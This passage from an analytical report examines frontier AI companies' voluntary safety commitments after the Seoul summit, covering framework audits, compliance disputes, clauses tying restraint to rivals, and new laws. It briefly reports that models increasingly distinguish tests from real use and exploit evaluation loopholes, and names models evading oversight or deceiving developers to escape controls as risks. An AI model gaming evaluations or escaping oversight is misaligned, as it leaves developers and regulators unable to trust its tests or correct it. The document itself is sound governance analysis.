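The two main promises differ greatly as focal points. The promise to publish a framework by February 2025 specifies an action and a date, and anyone can check online whether a company kept it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluator METR, counts twelve companies with published frameworks out of twenty signatories. Nobody could make a similar count for the promise to stop at intolerable risk, because each company decides for itself what risk is intolerable and whether its own model has reached that level.

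*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) takes a more favourable view of the promise not to develop or deploy, calling it a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. The wording is strong, but a rival can hardly ever see anyone keep the promise. A company that releases a model may have carefully established that the risks were below the threshold, or it may have taken no care at all. If the company does hold a model back, outsiders may never hear of it, because the company can call an unreleased product commercially sensitive.

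A small calculation shows how this can reduce trust. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that its rival means to keep the promise, and that one model in ten would exceed the rival's threshold even after mitigation. A sincere rival would release nine models in ten, while a racer would release all of them, so each release is weak evidence of racing. After seven releases in a row, the developer's confidence would drop below two thirds, the critical belief in the original payoff table, even if the rival were sincere and just hadn't built a dangerous model yet. Publishing convincing test results with each release would slow the decline, so the exceptions to transparency matter more than they seem.

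The word "intolerable" also suggests a firmer line than the companies drew. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces the idea of intolerable risk to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which rest on the claim that some risks should be prohibited instead of managed. The Seoul companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A developer can therefore sell a model with a dangerous capability if it thinks the safeguards are good enough. This may be a sensible rule for a technology with many uses, but it depends on how well the safeguards work, which rivals are much less able to judge than what the model can do.

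### Was the vagueness worth it?

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) argues for flexible commitments. Voluntary promises let companies be more open about how they reduce risk, and they could set a baseline for an informal industry consensus at a time when the American and Chinese governments had agreed on very little. That consensus depends heavily on how many companies sign and which countries they come from.

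The drafters had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, but only Zhipu AI signed. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies including DeepSeek signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. Parts of the wording were identical to the Seoul text, including promises on transparency and on red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses). The main omission was the Seoul text's emphasis on red lines and on what a company would do if it reached one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

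If so, the Seoul text lost some signatures even though companies could set their own thresholds, and even fewer would probably have signed a text with a common numerical limit. But the two documents also had different sponsors. The Chinese one came from a think tank and an industry alliance with close ties to the industry ministry, which gave companies a separate reason to sign, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the red lines.

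A second defence is that nobody knew enough to be precise. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises the discretionary language in company frameworks, but allows that it may be pragmatic while the technical questions are so uncertain.

The criticism is that the result was no shared threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three leading companies treat cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's lower threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. Anthropic once listed cyberattacks as a risk without deciding on a threshold, but its February 2026 policy dropped the category, so it has no threshold for them. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's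 threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom. A company with a weak or unverifiable threshold can claim to meet much the same commitments as a stricter competitor, which then comes under pressure to loosen its own threshold. They propose a common minimum that every company would measure in the same way, though each could set stricter limits.

For cyberattacks, they would base the minimum on expected harm. The expected harm from each type of attack is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage from a successful attack. The harm due to AI is the total across all types minus the total for a world without AI. This harm also depends on how the developer releases the model, since anyone can copy a model with open weights and strip out its safeguards.

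The method shows how hard it would have been to write a precise limit in 2024. According to one estimate that Anterola and colleagues use, cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An AI model that raised the total by 1% would add $1 billion in damage at the bottom of that range and $10 billion at the top. The other numbers in their cyber model are their own illustrative guesses, and they found too little evidence to propose a figure for biological weapons.

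This supports the second defence if a threshold is meant to measure danger accurately, but a threshold can serve as a focal point without being accurate. Schelling's respondents did not need Grand Central to be the best place in New York to meet, and McAdams and Nadler's spinner pointed at random. Legislators have since picked round numbers. Anterola and colleagues note that California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The companies could have adopted a similar rough figure at Seoul and refined it later. They would still have needed a common way to measure risk against it, and a badly placed threshold could have stopped useful models or let dangerous ones through.

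A weakness of the first defence is that if the text is loose enough for every rival to sign, signatures are little guide to which of them will hold back. A stricter text would have had fewer signatories, but the refusals would have been informative, as they are in Han and colleagues' model. Vagueness is therefore easier to defend if the aim was to start a conversation that would later produce a shared line. The ministers' plan for thresholds suggests that this was at least part of the aim. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) interprets that plan as a sign that governments were ready to challenge limits the industry had set for itself. It also cites a January 2025 consultation report by the non-profit The Future Society and its partners, which urged the Paris participants to supplement the companies' promises with concrete thresholds.

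### A shared account of the danger

The Bletchley governments also tried to bring beliefs about risk closer together. The British government told Parliament that a planned "State of the Science" report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would help build a shared understanding of what frontier AI could do and how it could cause harm. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), was ready for the Seoul summit. In a foreword, the British government praised the report for exposing significant gaps in current knowledge.

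The first full edition, now called the International AI Safety Report, came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before Paris. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) names the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the inspiration, and says that 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its 96 experts. (Mila is the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.)

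In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They narrowed its subject to risks that arise at the frontier, leaving out topics such as bias and copyright that the first edition had covered. They wrote the report to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma": AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so governments risk entrenching measures that don't work if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait.

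In the models of the AI race, joint restraint depends on how much both states fear a catastrophe, so a report like this could matter a great deal. Because the report is public and its advisory panel includes nominees from China, Europe and India, each government also knows what the others have read.

However, it does not show what the others believe. The expert panel gave only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues state that their findings do not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported the work. They also make no policy recommendations. This independence probably makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to take part, much as loose wording made the Frontier Commitments easier to sign. Even so, the panel's published list of countries for 2026 includes China but not the United States. The report also can't act as a correlating device, since it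 contains no recommendation that developers hold back or go ahead.

The conclusions also leave room for disagreement. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, so a government that expects a slowdown and one that expects an acceleration can both cite the same page.

The UN has since set up a similar body with broader membership. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a panel of 40 members from all five UN regions, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report in 2026 raised the same problem, that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. According to Mila, the panel decided not to make policy recommendations, to keep its work from becoming politicized.

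One finding in the 2026 safety report makes the Frontier Commitments harder to rely on. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A company might then honestly report that its model was below the threshold and be wrong. Its rivals have read the same warning, which gives them a reason to discount the company's report even if they trust its honesty.

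## What companies published and whether they complied

Under the Frontier Commitments, companies promised to publish a safety framework, carry out the tests it describes, and hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their own limits. The evidence is best for the first promise, which was also the easiest to keep, because anyone can check whether a framework exists. Outsiders know about the tests mainly from the companies' own reports, and they may never learn that a company held a model back.

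### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online tracker, divides the twenty signatories as follows.

| Safety framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind) |
| Published after the Seoul summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI (final version August 2025) |
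| Related document only | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| None | 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks, which leaves the total at twelve as of December 2025. Two of the companies without one still had none the following summer, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. They were Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. (The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.)

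Compliance varied by country. Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the six from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and none of the three from China.

Most of the nine frameworks that followed Seoul appeared in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. The timing is good evidence that the deadline affected when companies published, but weaker evidence that they would not have published otherwise, because the practice was already spreading. The UK government acknowledged this at the end of the Seoul summit when it announced that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so".

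Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind started publishing before the Seoul summit, though Google DeepMind did so only days before and may have had the meeting in mind. The summit therefore mostly affected publication by companies that were trying to catch up, such as Meta, Amazon and xAI. That could still matter a lot, because in Roussel and colleagues' model the laggard is harder to persuade to pause than the frontrunner.

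Some companies met the deadline only in part. A week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had left at least part of the promise unfulfilled. xAI had published only a draft by then.

Companies can also change their frameworks after publishing them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, including four dated between February and May 2026. Some revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but rivals have to keep checking to know what Anthropic has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's assessment of the twelve documents, points out that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening unless companies log and justify their changes.

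### What the frameworks contain

The signatories had promised to set thresholds and to stop if they could not keep risks below them. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere had none. This count is slightly strict because the Seoul text allowed other kinds of threshold, but fewer than a third of the signatories appear to have put the main promise fully in writing.

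SaferAI graded the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and G42 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* holds a practice that is a few years old to the standards of industries that have had decades to develop theirs. Comparing the companies with one another may be fairer. A company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

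Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is what a rival would most need to know. Most referred to "severe" or "acceptable" risk without giving a measurable condition.

SaferAI checked whether a framework contains a commitment and did not judge how well it would work. A company could rank well with a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which may have contributed to G42's third-place ranking.

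The Future of Life Institute instead gave evidence on nine companies to seven experts, who graded them in six areas covered by 37 indicators. The experts chose their own weights, not all of them graded every area, and the institute averaged the results. On a scale where an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2, Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The other six scored 1.32 or less. The institute's grades in the table are for safety frameworks alone, and those for December 2025 come from its earlier *AI Safety Index* (2025).

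| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Institute's grade, December 2025 | Institute's grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The two audits aren't independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Their results still differ on Google DeepMind, which SaferAI put just below Meta because of Google DeepMind's discretionary wording.

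Anthropic's grade from the institute rose even though the company gave up its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished its scoring. One of the institute's reviewers judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the reviewers gave Anthropic credit for detailed definitions and risk tiers, and for outside review of its risk reports. The grade is a poor guide for a developer trying to predict whether Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model, because the promise to pause matters more to that prediction.

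### Testing and reporting

Two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic and Meta as having implemented most of the safeguards in their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still doing so. Anthropic's entry comes from its own answer to a survey. The institute acknowledges it can't verify such claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

Reviewers found documented testing at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. That order would satisfy a promise to test before release, but it gives less protection against what a model might do before then, including evading human oversight, one of the two dangers that ministers named at Seoul.

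*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored sixteen companies on an earlier set of eight commitments to the American government, which most of the companies made in 2023. The study split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only where a company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two scorers worked separately and agreed on about three quarters of the decisions. The average score was a little over half, with OpenAI at 83%, Anthropic at 80% and Apple at 13%.

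The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and eleven of the sixteen got no points. Some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, and the White House had not asked them to publish evidence of it. The companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no products that generate either and got the points automatically.

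The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a signature can reflect what a company was already doing rather than a change in what it does. The same could be true of Seoul, where three of the signatories had frameworks before the commitments existed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did because of a promise, perhaps six months after making it, but the Frontier Commitments include no such report.

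xAI provides the plainest gap between a document and conduct. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released the model Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its safety tests), although the framework had promised to share evaluation results. SaferAI reports that Grok 4's performance on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework came out the next month, without those thresholds.

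### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's case was less clear, and it drew more attention from politicians. On 25 March 2025 the company made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free for anyone to use, without publishing any information about safety tests. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the release had no model card because it was "experimental". Within a week, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) described the omission as an apparent violation of the company's promises to the White House and at Seoul.

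Google published a model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it replaced the card with a 17-page version that included detailed results. In it, Google concluded that the model had become significantly better at tasks such as hacking without becoming dangerous. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organized by PauseAI. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that they accused the company of breaking the Frontier Commitments by releasing the model without key safety information. They also objected that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. The letter called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

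Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It told Fortune that its models undergo rigorous checks by the British institute and other third parties, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This statement, made five months after the model's release, answered the question about government testing.

The Seoul text can support either side. Google had promised to be open about its risk assessments and any outside involvement in them, but it had not promised to publish by a set date for each model, and the text doesn't mention experimental releases. On a literal reading, a report that came a month late may have complied. On the parliamentarians' reading, a promise of transparency does little good if the public can use a model for weeks before seeing its test results, and calling the model experimental doesn't change who can use it. The second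 reading fits the purpose of the promise better, but nobody had the authority to decide between them.

The case also gives some idea of the penalty for breaking a promise. Reporters asked questions within days, and the model card appeared soon afterwards, so embarrassment may have had some effect. However, British politicians had an obvious reason to focus on the only frontier developer headquartered in their country, and they gave less attention to Meta and xAI, which had worse records of publishing test results. A penalty that depends on a company's location and prior reputation does little to make all the signatories' promises believable, and it may even fall hardest on companies that usually comply.

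### Whether a framework has stopped a model

The best-known case of a company holding back a finished model is Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic restricted access to in the first half of 2026. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, and it could write working attacks without human help, sometimes for less than $50 a run. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards.

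This decision is hard to credit to the safety framework. The danger was hacking, and Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic's February 2026 policy had dropped cyberattacks as a category, so it had no threshold that Mythos could have crossed. This suggests that a company will sometimes restrain itself when its framework does not require it to, perhaps from fear of the damage or the blame, but it is poor evidence that a summit promise was the reason.

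Later events had even less to do with voluntary commitments. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

A framework could still have prevented harm without outsiders noticing. The frameworks generally require a company to improve its security and safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and to halt only if those measures fall short. If a company showed restraint by spending six extra weeks on safeguards, its rivals would have seen only the launch date. Public evidence therefore can't establish how often the promise to stop has worked.

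The Future of Life Institute found that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all loosened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting alternative.

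### How far the practice reached in China

None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, nor have DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign at Seoul. Among the nine companies in the institute's index, five of the seven signatories had frameworks and neither non-signatory did. This comparison can't separate the effect of signing from the effect of being based in China, because both non-signatories are Chinese, as is one of the two signatories without a framework.

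Chinese companies also had less need for such documents at home. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) cautioned that these firms already work under binding rules and rely less on self-governance. Since 2023, providers of generative AI in China have had to remove unlawful content, adjust the models that produced it and report to the authorities. But these rules mostly control information and don't directly address catastrophic risk. The domestic commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024 were closer to the Seoul text, though without its emphasis on red lines.

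Z.ai has sent mixed signals. Unlike Alibaba and DeepSeek, it answered the institute's survey, and by December 2025 it had indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risk. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, is the only head of the nine companies to have endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. Yet the company had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. The institute's reviewers described leaving such questions to government guidance as "complete passivity".

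None of this would do much to reassure an American developer. A Chinese company might follow its government's rules and report everything it should, but if the reports go only to Chinese officials, American developers won't learn that it is holding back. Zhang's signature is public, but the ban he endorsed would bind everyone. Like Hassabis's answer at Davos, his signature suggests a preference for joint restraint but doesn't show what his company would do alone.

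### From voluntary promise to legal duty

Since 2025, lawmakers in Europe and in three American states have turned parts of the practice into law.

| Rule | What it adds | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign must define measurable risk tiers and give regulators a framework | Underlying duties took effect in August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it | January 2026 |
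| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers must undergo yearly independent audits | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, Meta declined, and the Chinese companies have taken no public position. The code is more precise than the Seoul text about risk tiers. As METR quotes it, signatories must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

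Developers may not see the frameworks that their rivals give to regulators. Mistral AI signed the code without publishing a framework, so other developers can't tell what it has promised, even if it gives the European authorities everything they require. A regulator can enforce a rule in private, but a private document is much less useful for coordinating developers' expectations.

California's law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The company writes the framework, so the law makes its commitments binding without specifying what they must be. SaferAI notes that a breach can cost up to $1 million, though it remains legally unclear what counts as one, and that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. This gives companies an incentive to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to breach.

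The fines are also small. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by The Paypers, New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. Even the smallest of these developers would take in that much revenue in less than a day. In the model of a broken promise, the penalty has to exceed what a racer gains by deceiving its rivals to deter it, and this fine almost certainly doesn't. Any stronger deterrent would have to come from publicity or from the penalties for repeated violations.

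The reporting duties may matter more. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and both states require a warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incidents they list include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, so the law fills a gap that the voluntary promises left. If officials published these reports, every developer could also get the same warning at the same time.

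In all the audits, outsiders have to take companies at their word. An Illinois law addresses this weakness by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which will begin four years after the Seoul summit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits.

### Whether the laws needed the summits

These laws may be the most durable result the summits helped produce. A company that loses interest must still publish a framework, and the duty doesn't lapse because a government stops attending meetings. The argument for giving the summits some credit is that more companies published frameworks after Seoul. Before then, a lawmaker who wanted to require frameworks could point to three examples. By the end of 2025 there were twelve, from companies in several countries, and it was harder to argue that the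 requirement was impractical. SaferAI similarly argues that when one company adopts a particular measure, others find it harder to call that measure infeasible.

The dates are evidence against crediting the summits with the companies' safety policies or the laws. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September, before the Bletchley summit. Two months earlier, the companies had made promises to the White House that they intended to keep until regulation covered the same issues, so lawmakers already had an invitation to legislate. By 2023, researchers were already scoring companies against the European Parliament's proposal for the AI Act. The laws also include duties that the Seoul text lacks, such as incident deadlines and compulsory audits, which suggests that legislators had ideas of their own.

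Some legislation would probably have come without the summits. If so many companies had not already been writing frameworks, it might have taken a different form, such as licences or fixed technical limits. The summits' most likely contribution was to make frameworks the standard thing a law could require, earlier and in more countries than the leading developers' example alone would have done.

Even granting that, the laws are weak evidence of equilibrium selection, because a fine or a compulsory audit changes the payoffs, however slightly. The months after the laws began to apply also fit the view that companies make voluntary promises to avert regulation and weaken them once a law exists. In December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it. Two months later, it loosened its voluntary policy. The Future of Life Institute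 saw companies publish fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, while the leading developers retreated from their promises to pause, which none of these laws required.

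## Clauses that tie a company's restraint to its rivals

Developers rarely say in public how they expect competitors to behave. Their safety frameworks are the closest thing to a record of those expectations, because several contain a rival clause, a passage that makes the company's restraint depend on what competitors do. A company that writes such a clause has presumably considered that a rival might race. Publishing the clause also lets every other developer know when the company might stop holding back.

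### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made almost no allowance for what rivals did. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' capabilities outran its safety measures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the possibility of other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic planned to consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible.

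Anthropic added a broader exception to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in October 2024, five months after signing the Frontier Commitments. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the new version, identifies the exception in a footnote to the rules on policy changes, and the footnote was still in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025. It applies if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because it would be adding little to the danger. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

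The reasoning that one more unguarded model adds only a small risk is itself risky when several companies use it. Suppose the first unguarded model raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 5%, and each further one adds half a percentage point. If ten more companies each released one, each could call its contribution small, but together they would raise the chance from 5% to 10%.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the unilateral promise to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix sets out three situations in which competitors affect its decisions:

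- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try hard to do as well but won't necessarily delay.

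"Highly capable" sets a high bar. In version 3.0 it meant roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

None of these promises covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the 2023 promise would have required the greatest sacrifice from Anthropic. The company clarified in April that it might also pause in other cases. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the three situations. This allows for restraint, but a rival can't predict much from a promise to consider pausing.

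### What the other developers wrote

OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Under the framework, the company must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it can then lower its safeguards only in the same area of capability. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it.

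Under another passage in the same framework, OpenAI's internal safety advisory group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' dangerous models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Anthropic made the opposite choice in 2023 and left other companies' models out of the baseline. The passage doesn't repeat the requirement to announce a change, so a rival's carelessness could affect OpenAI's decisions without anybody formally using the rival clause.

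OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. In August it announced that it would revise the framework, but the announcement didn't mention the rival clause.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was less definite. Its February 2025 version recommended some measures to the whole industry because they would protect society only if all relevant companies took them. It said Google's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted something similar, but didn't specify which companies had to act or how Google would decide that enough of them had.

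Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached critical risk if the company could not reduce the danger. But in the passages that METR quotes, Meta defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If "uniquely" means beyond what other available models can do, a competitor's release could move Meta's model back below the threshold. xAI's framework had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development, so it made no promise about development that a rival clause could weaken.

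### The clauses as strategies

| Framework | Passage on rivals | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Rivals' models are no excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Restrain always |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without them | Restrain unless a rival is seen racing |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption may depend on similar steps by others | Restrain only if others do, loosely worded |
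| OpenAI, April 2025 | May lower safeguards after confirming a rival's unsafe release | Restrain unless a rival is seen racing |
| Meta, as of December 2025 | Stops at critical risk, but counts only what its model uniquely enables | Restrain always, with a threshold that rivals might move |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Delays if well ahead or if all close rivals are careful | Restrain only if others do, or if well ahead |

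These strategies describe what companies promised, and a company may show more restraint than it promised. They also simplify the texts, which mostly allow but do not require a company to loosen its safeguards.

When developers make their restraint depend on their rivals', a single company can end joint restraint but can't restore it alone. Suppose six developers are all holding back, and each has a policy of restraining itself unless it sees a rival racing. If one openly releases a dangerous model without safeguards, the other five are allowed to race too under their policies. If they do, and the first company then reconsiders, it will see five rivals racing and have no reason under its own policy to stop.

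Mistakes can have the same effect. If each of five rivals has a 5% chance per year of appearing to race, whether or not it is, the chance that at least one appears to is 23% within a year and 54% within three years. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts guards against false alarms. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, which limits how far it can loosen its own safeguards, but if that rival loosens its safeguards again, OpenAI could too.

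If each company holds back only when its rivals do, one company that starts racing also frees the others to race. But joint restraint may never begin. Suppose all six developers are careful, and each has a 70% chance of being able to prove it to the others. A given company then has only a 17% chance of getting convincing proof from all five rivals. In the other 83% of cases, its policy doesn't require it to hold back, even though all its rivals are careful. A company that holds back unless it sees a rival racing would do so in all of these cases.

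The two conditional strategies therefore differ most when companies can't see much of what their rivals are doing, as is usually the case. Anthropic switched from one to the other in February 2026. Before then, it needed evidence that a rival was being careless in order to loosen its own safeguards. Now it is bound to match its close rivals' care only if it has evidence that all of them are being careful.

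A group in which everyone waits for the others also needs somebody to go first. Anthropic's 2023 promise could have put it in that role, like the most willing protesters in Chwe's account. Under its current policy, Anthropic would go first only if it were well ahead. This fits Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a frontrunner with a large lead can pause, but it helps little when companies are nearly level, which is where coordination has the most scope in their model.

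Rival clauses can support restraint too, because they are also threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gets 4 a round if all companies show restraint, 5 if it races alone and 2 if they all race. A company that races therefore gains 1 a round until the others notice, but loses 2 a round after that if they respond by racing. If they notice after one round, racing leaves the company worse off on average when the chance of each further round is above one third. If they take two rounds to notice, that chance has to be above 58%. A credible rival clause could thus make joint restraint stable even where a single round would favour racing, as the threat of retaliation does in the RAND model. But "may adjust" is a weak threat, and it would not deter a company that expects to win the race before anyone notices.

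### Why companies say they can't hold back alone

Anthropic's main argument in version 3.0 is that a careful company can make the world less safe by stopping. If it paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In comments to TIME reported by Semafor, an executive questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

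A company could be right to race to keep the lead from a less careful rival, and this could still be a bad rule for the industry. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can apply the same reasoning, and probably most of them think so. If each one does, they all end up racing, even if they would all prefer to stop together. In game theory terms, this is an ordinary coordination failure, though each developer can describe its own racing as a public service.

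Anthropic also acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while careless ones moved ahead, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. So it loosened its promise because of what it expected, not because it had caught a rival racing without safeguards. Under the coordination account, expectations should matter, but the trigger should be a rival openly dropping its restraint, and that hadn't happened.

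The company gave other reasons as well. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described three problems with the old policy:

- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too much to call the risk low but too little to prove it high.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments were putting competitiveness and growth first.
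- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic cited both "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in comments to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. Because the company named competitors, governments and weak evidence about danger, its explanation is consistent with both the focal-point reading and the alternatives.

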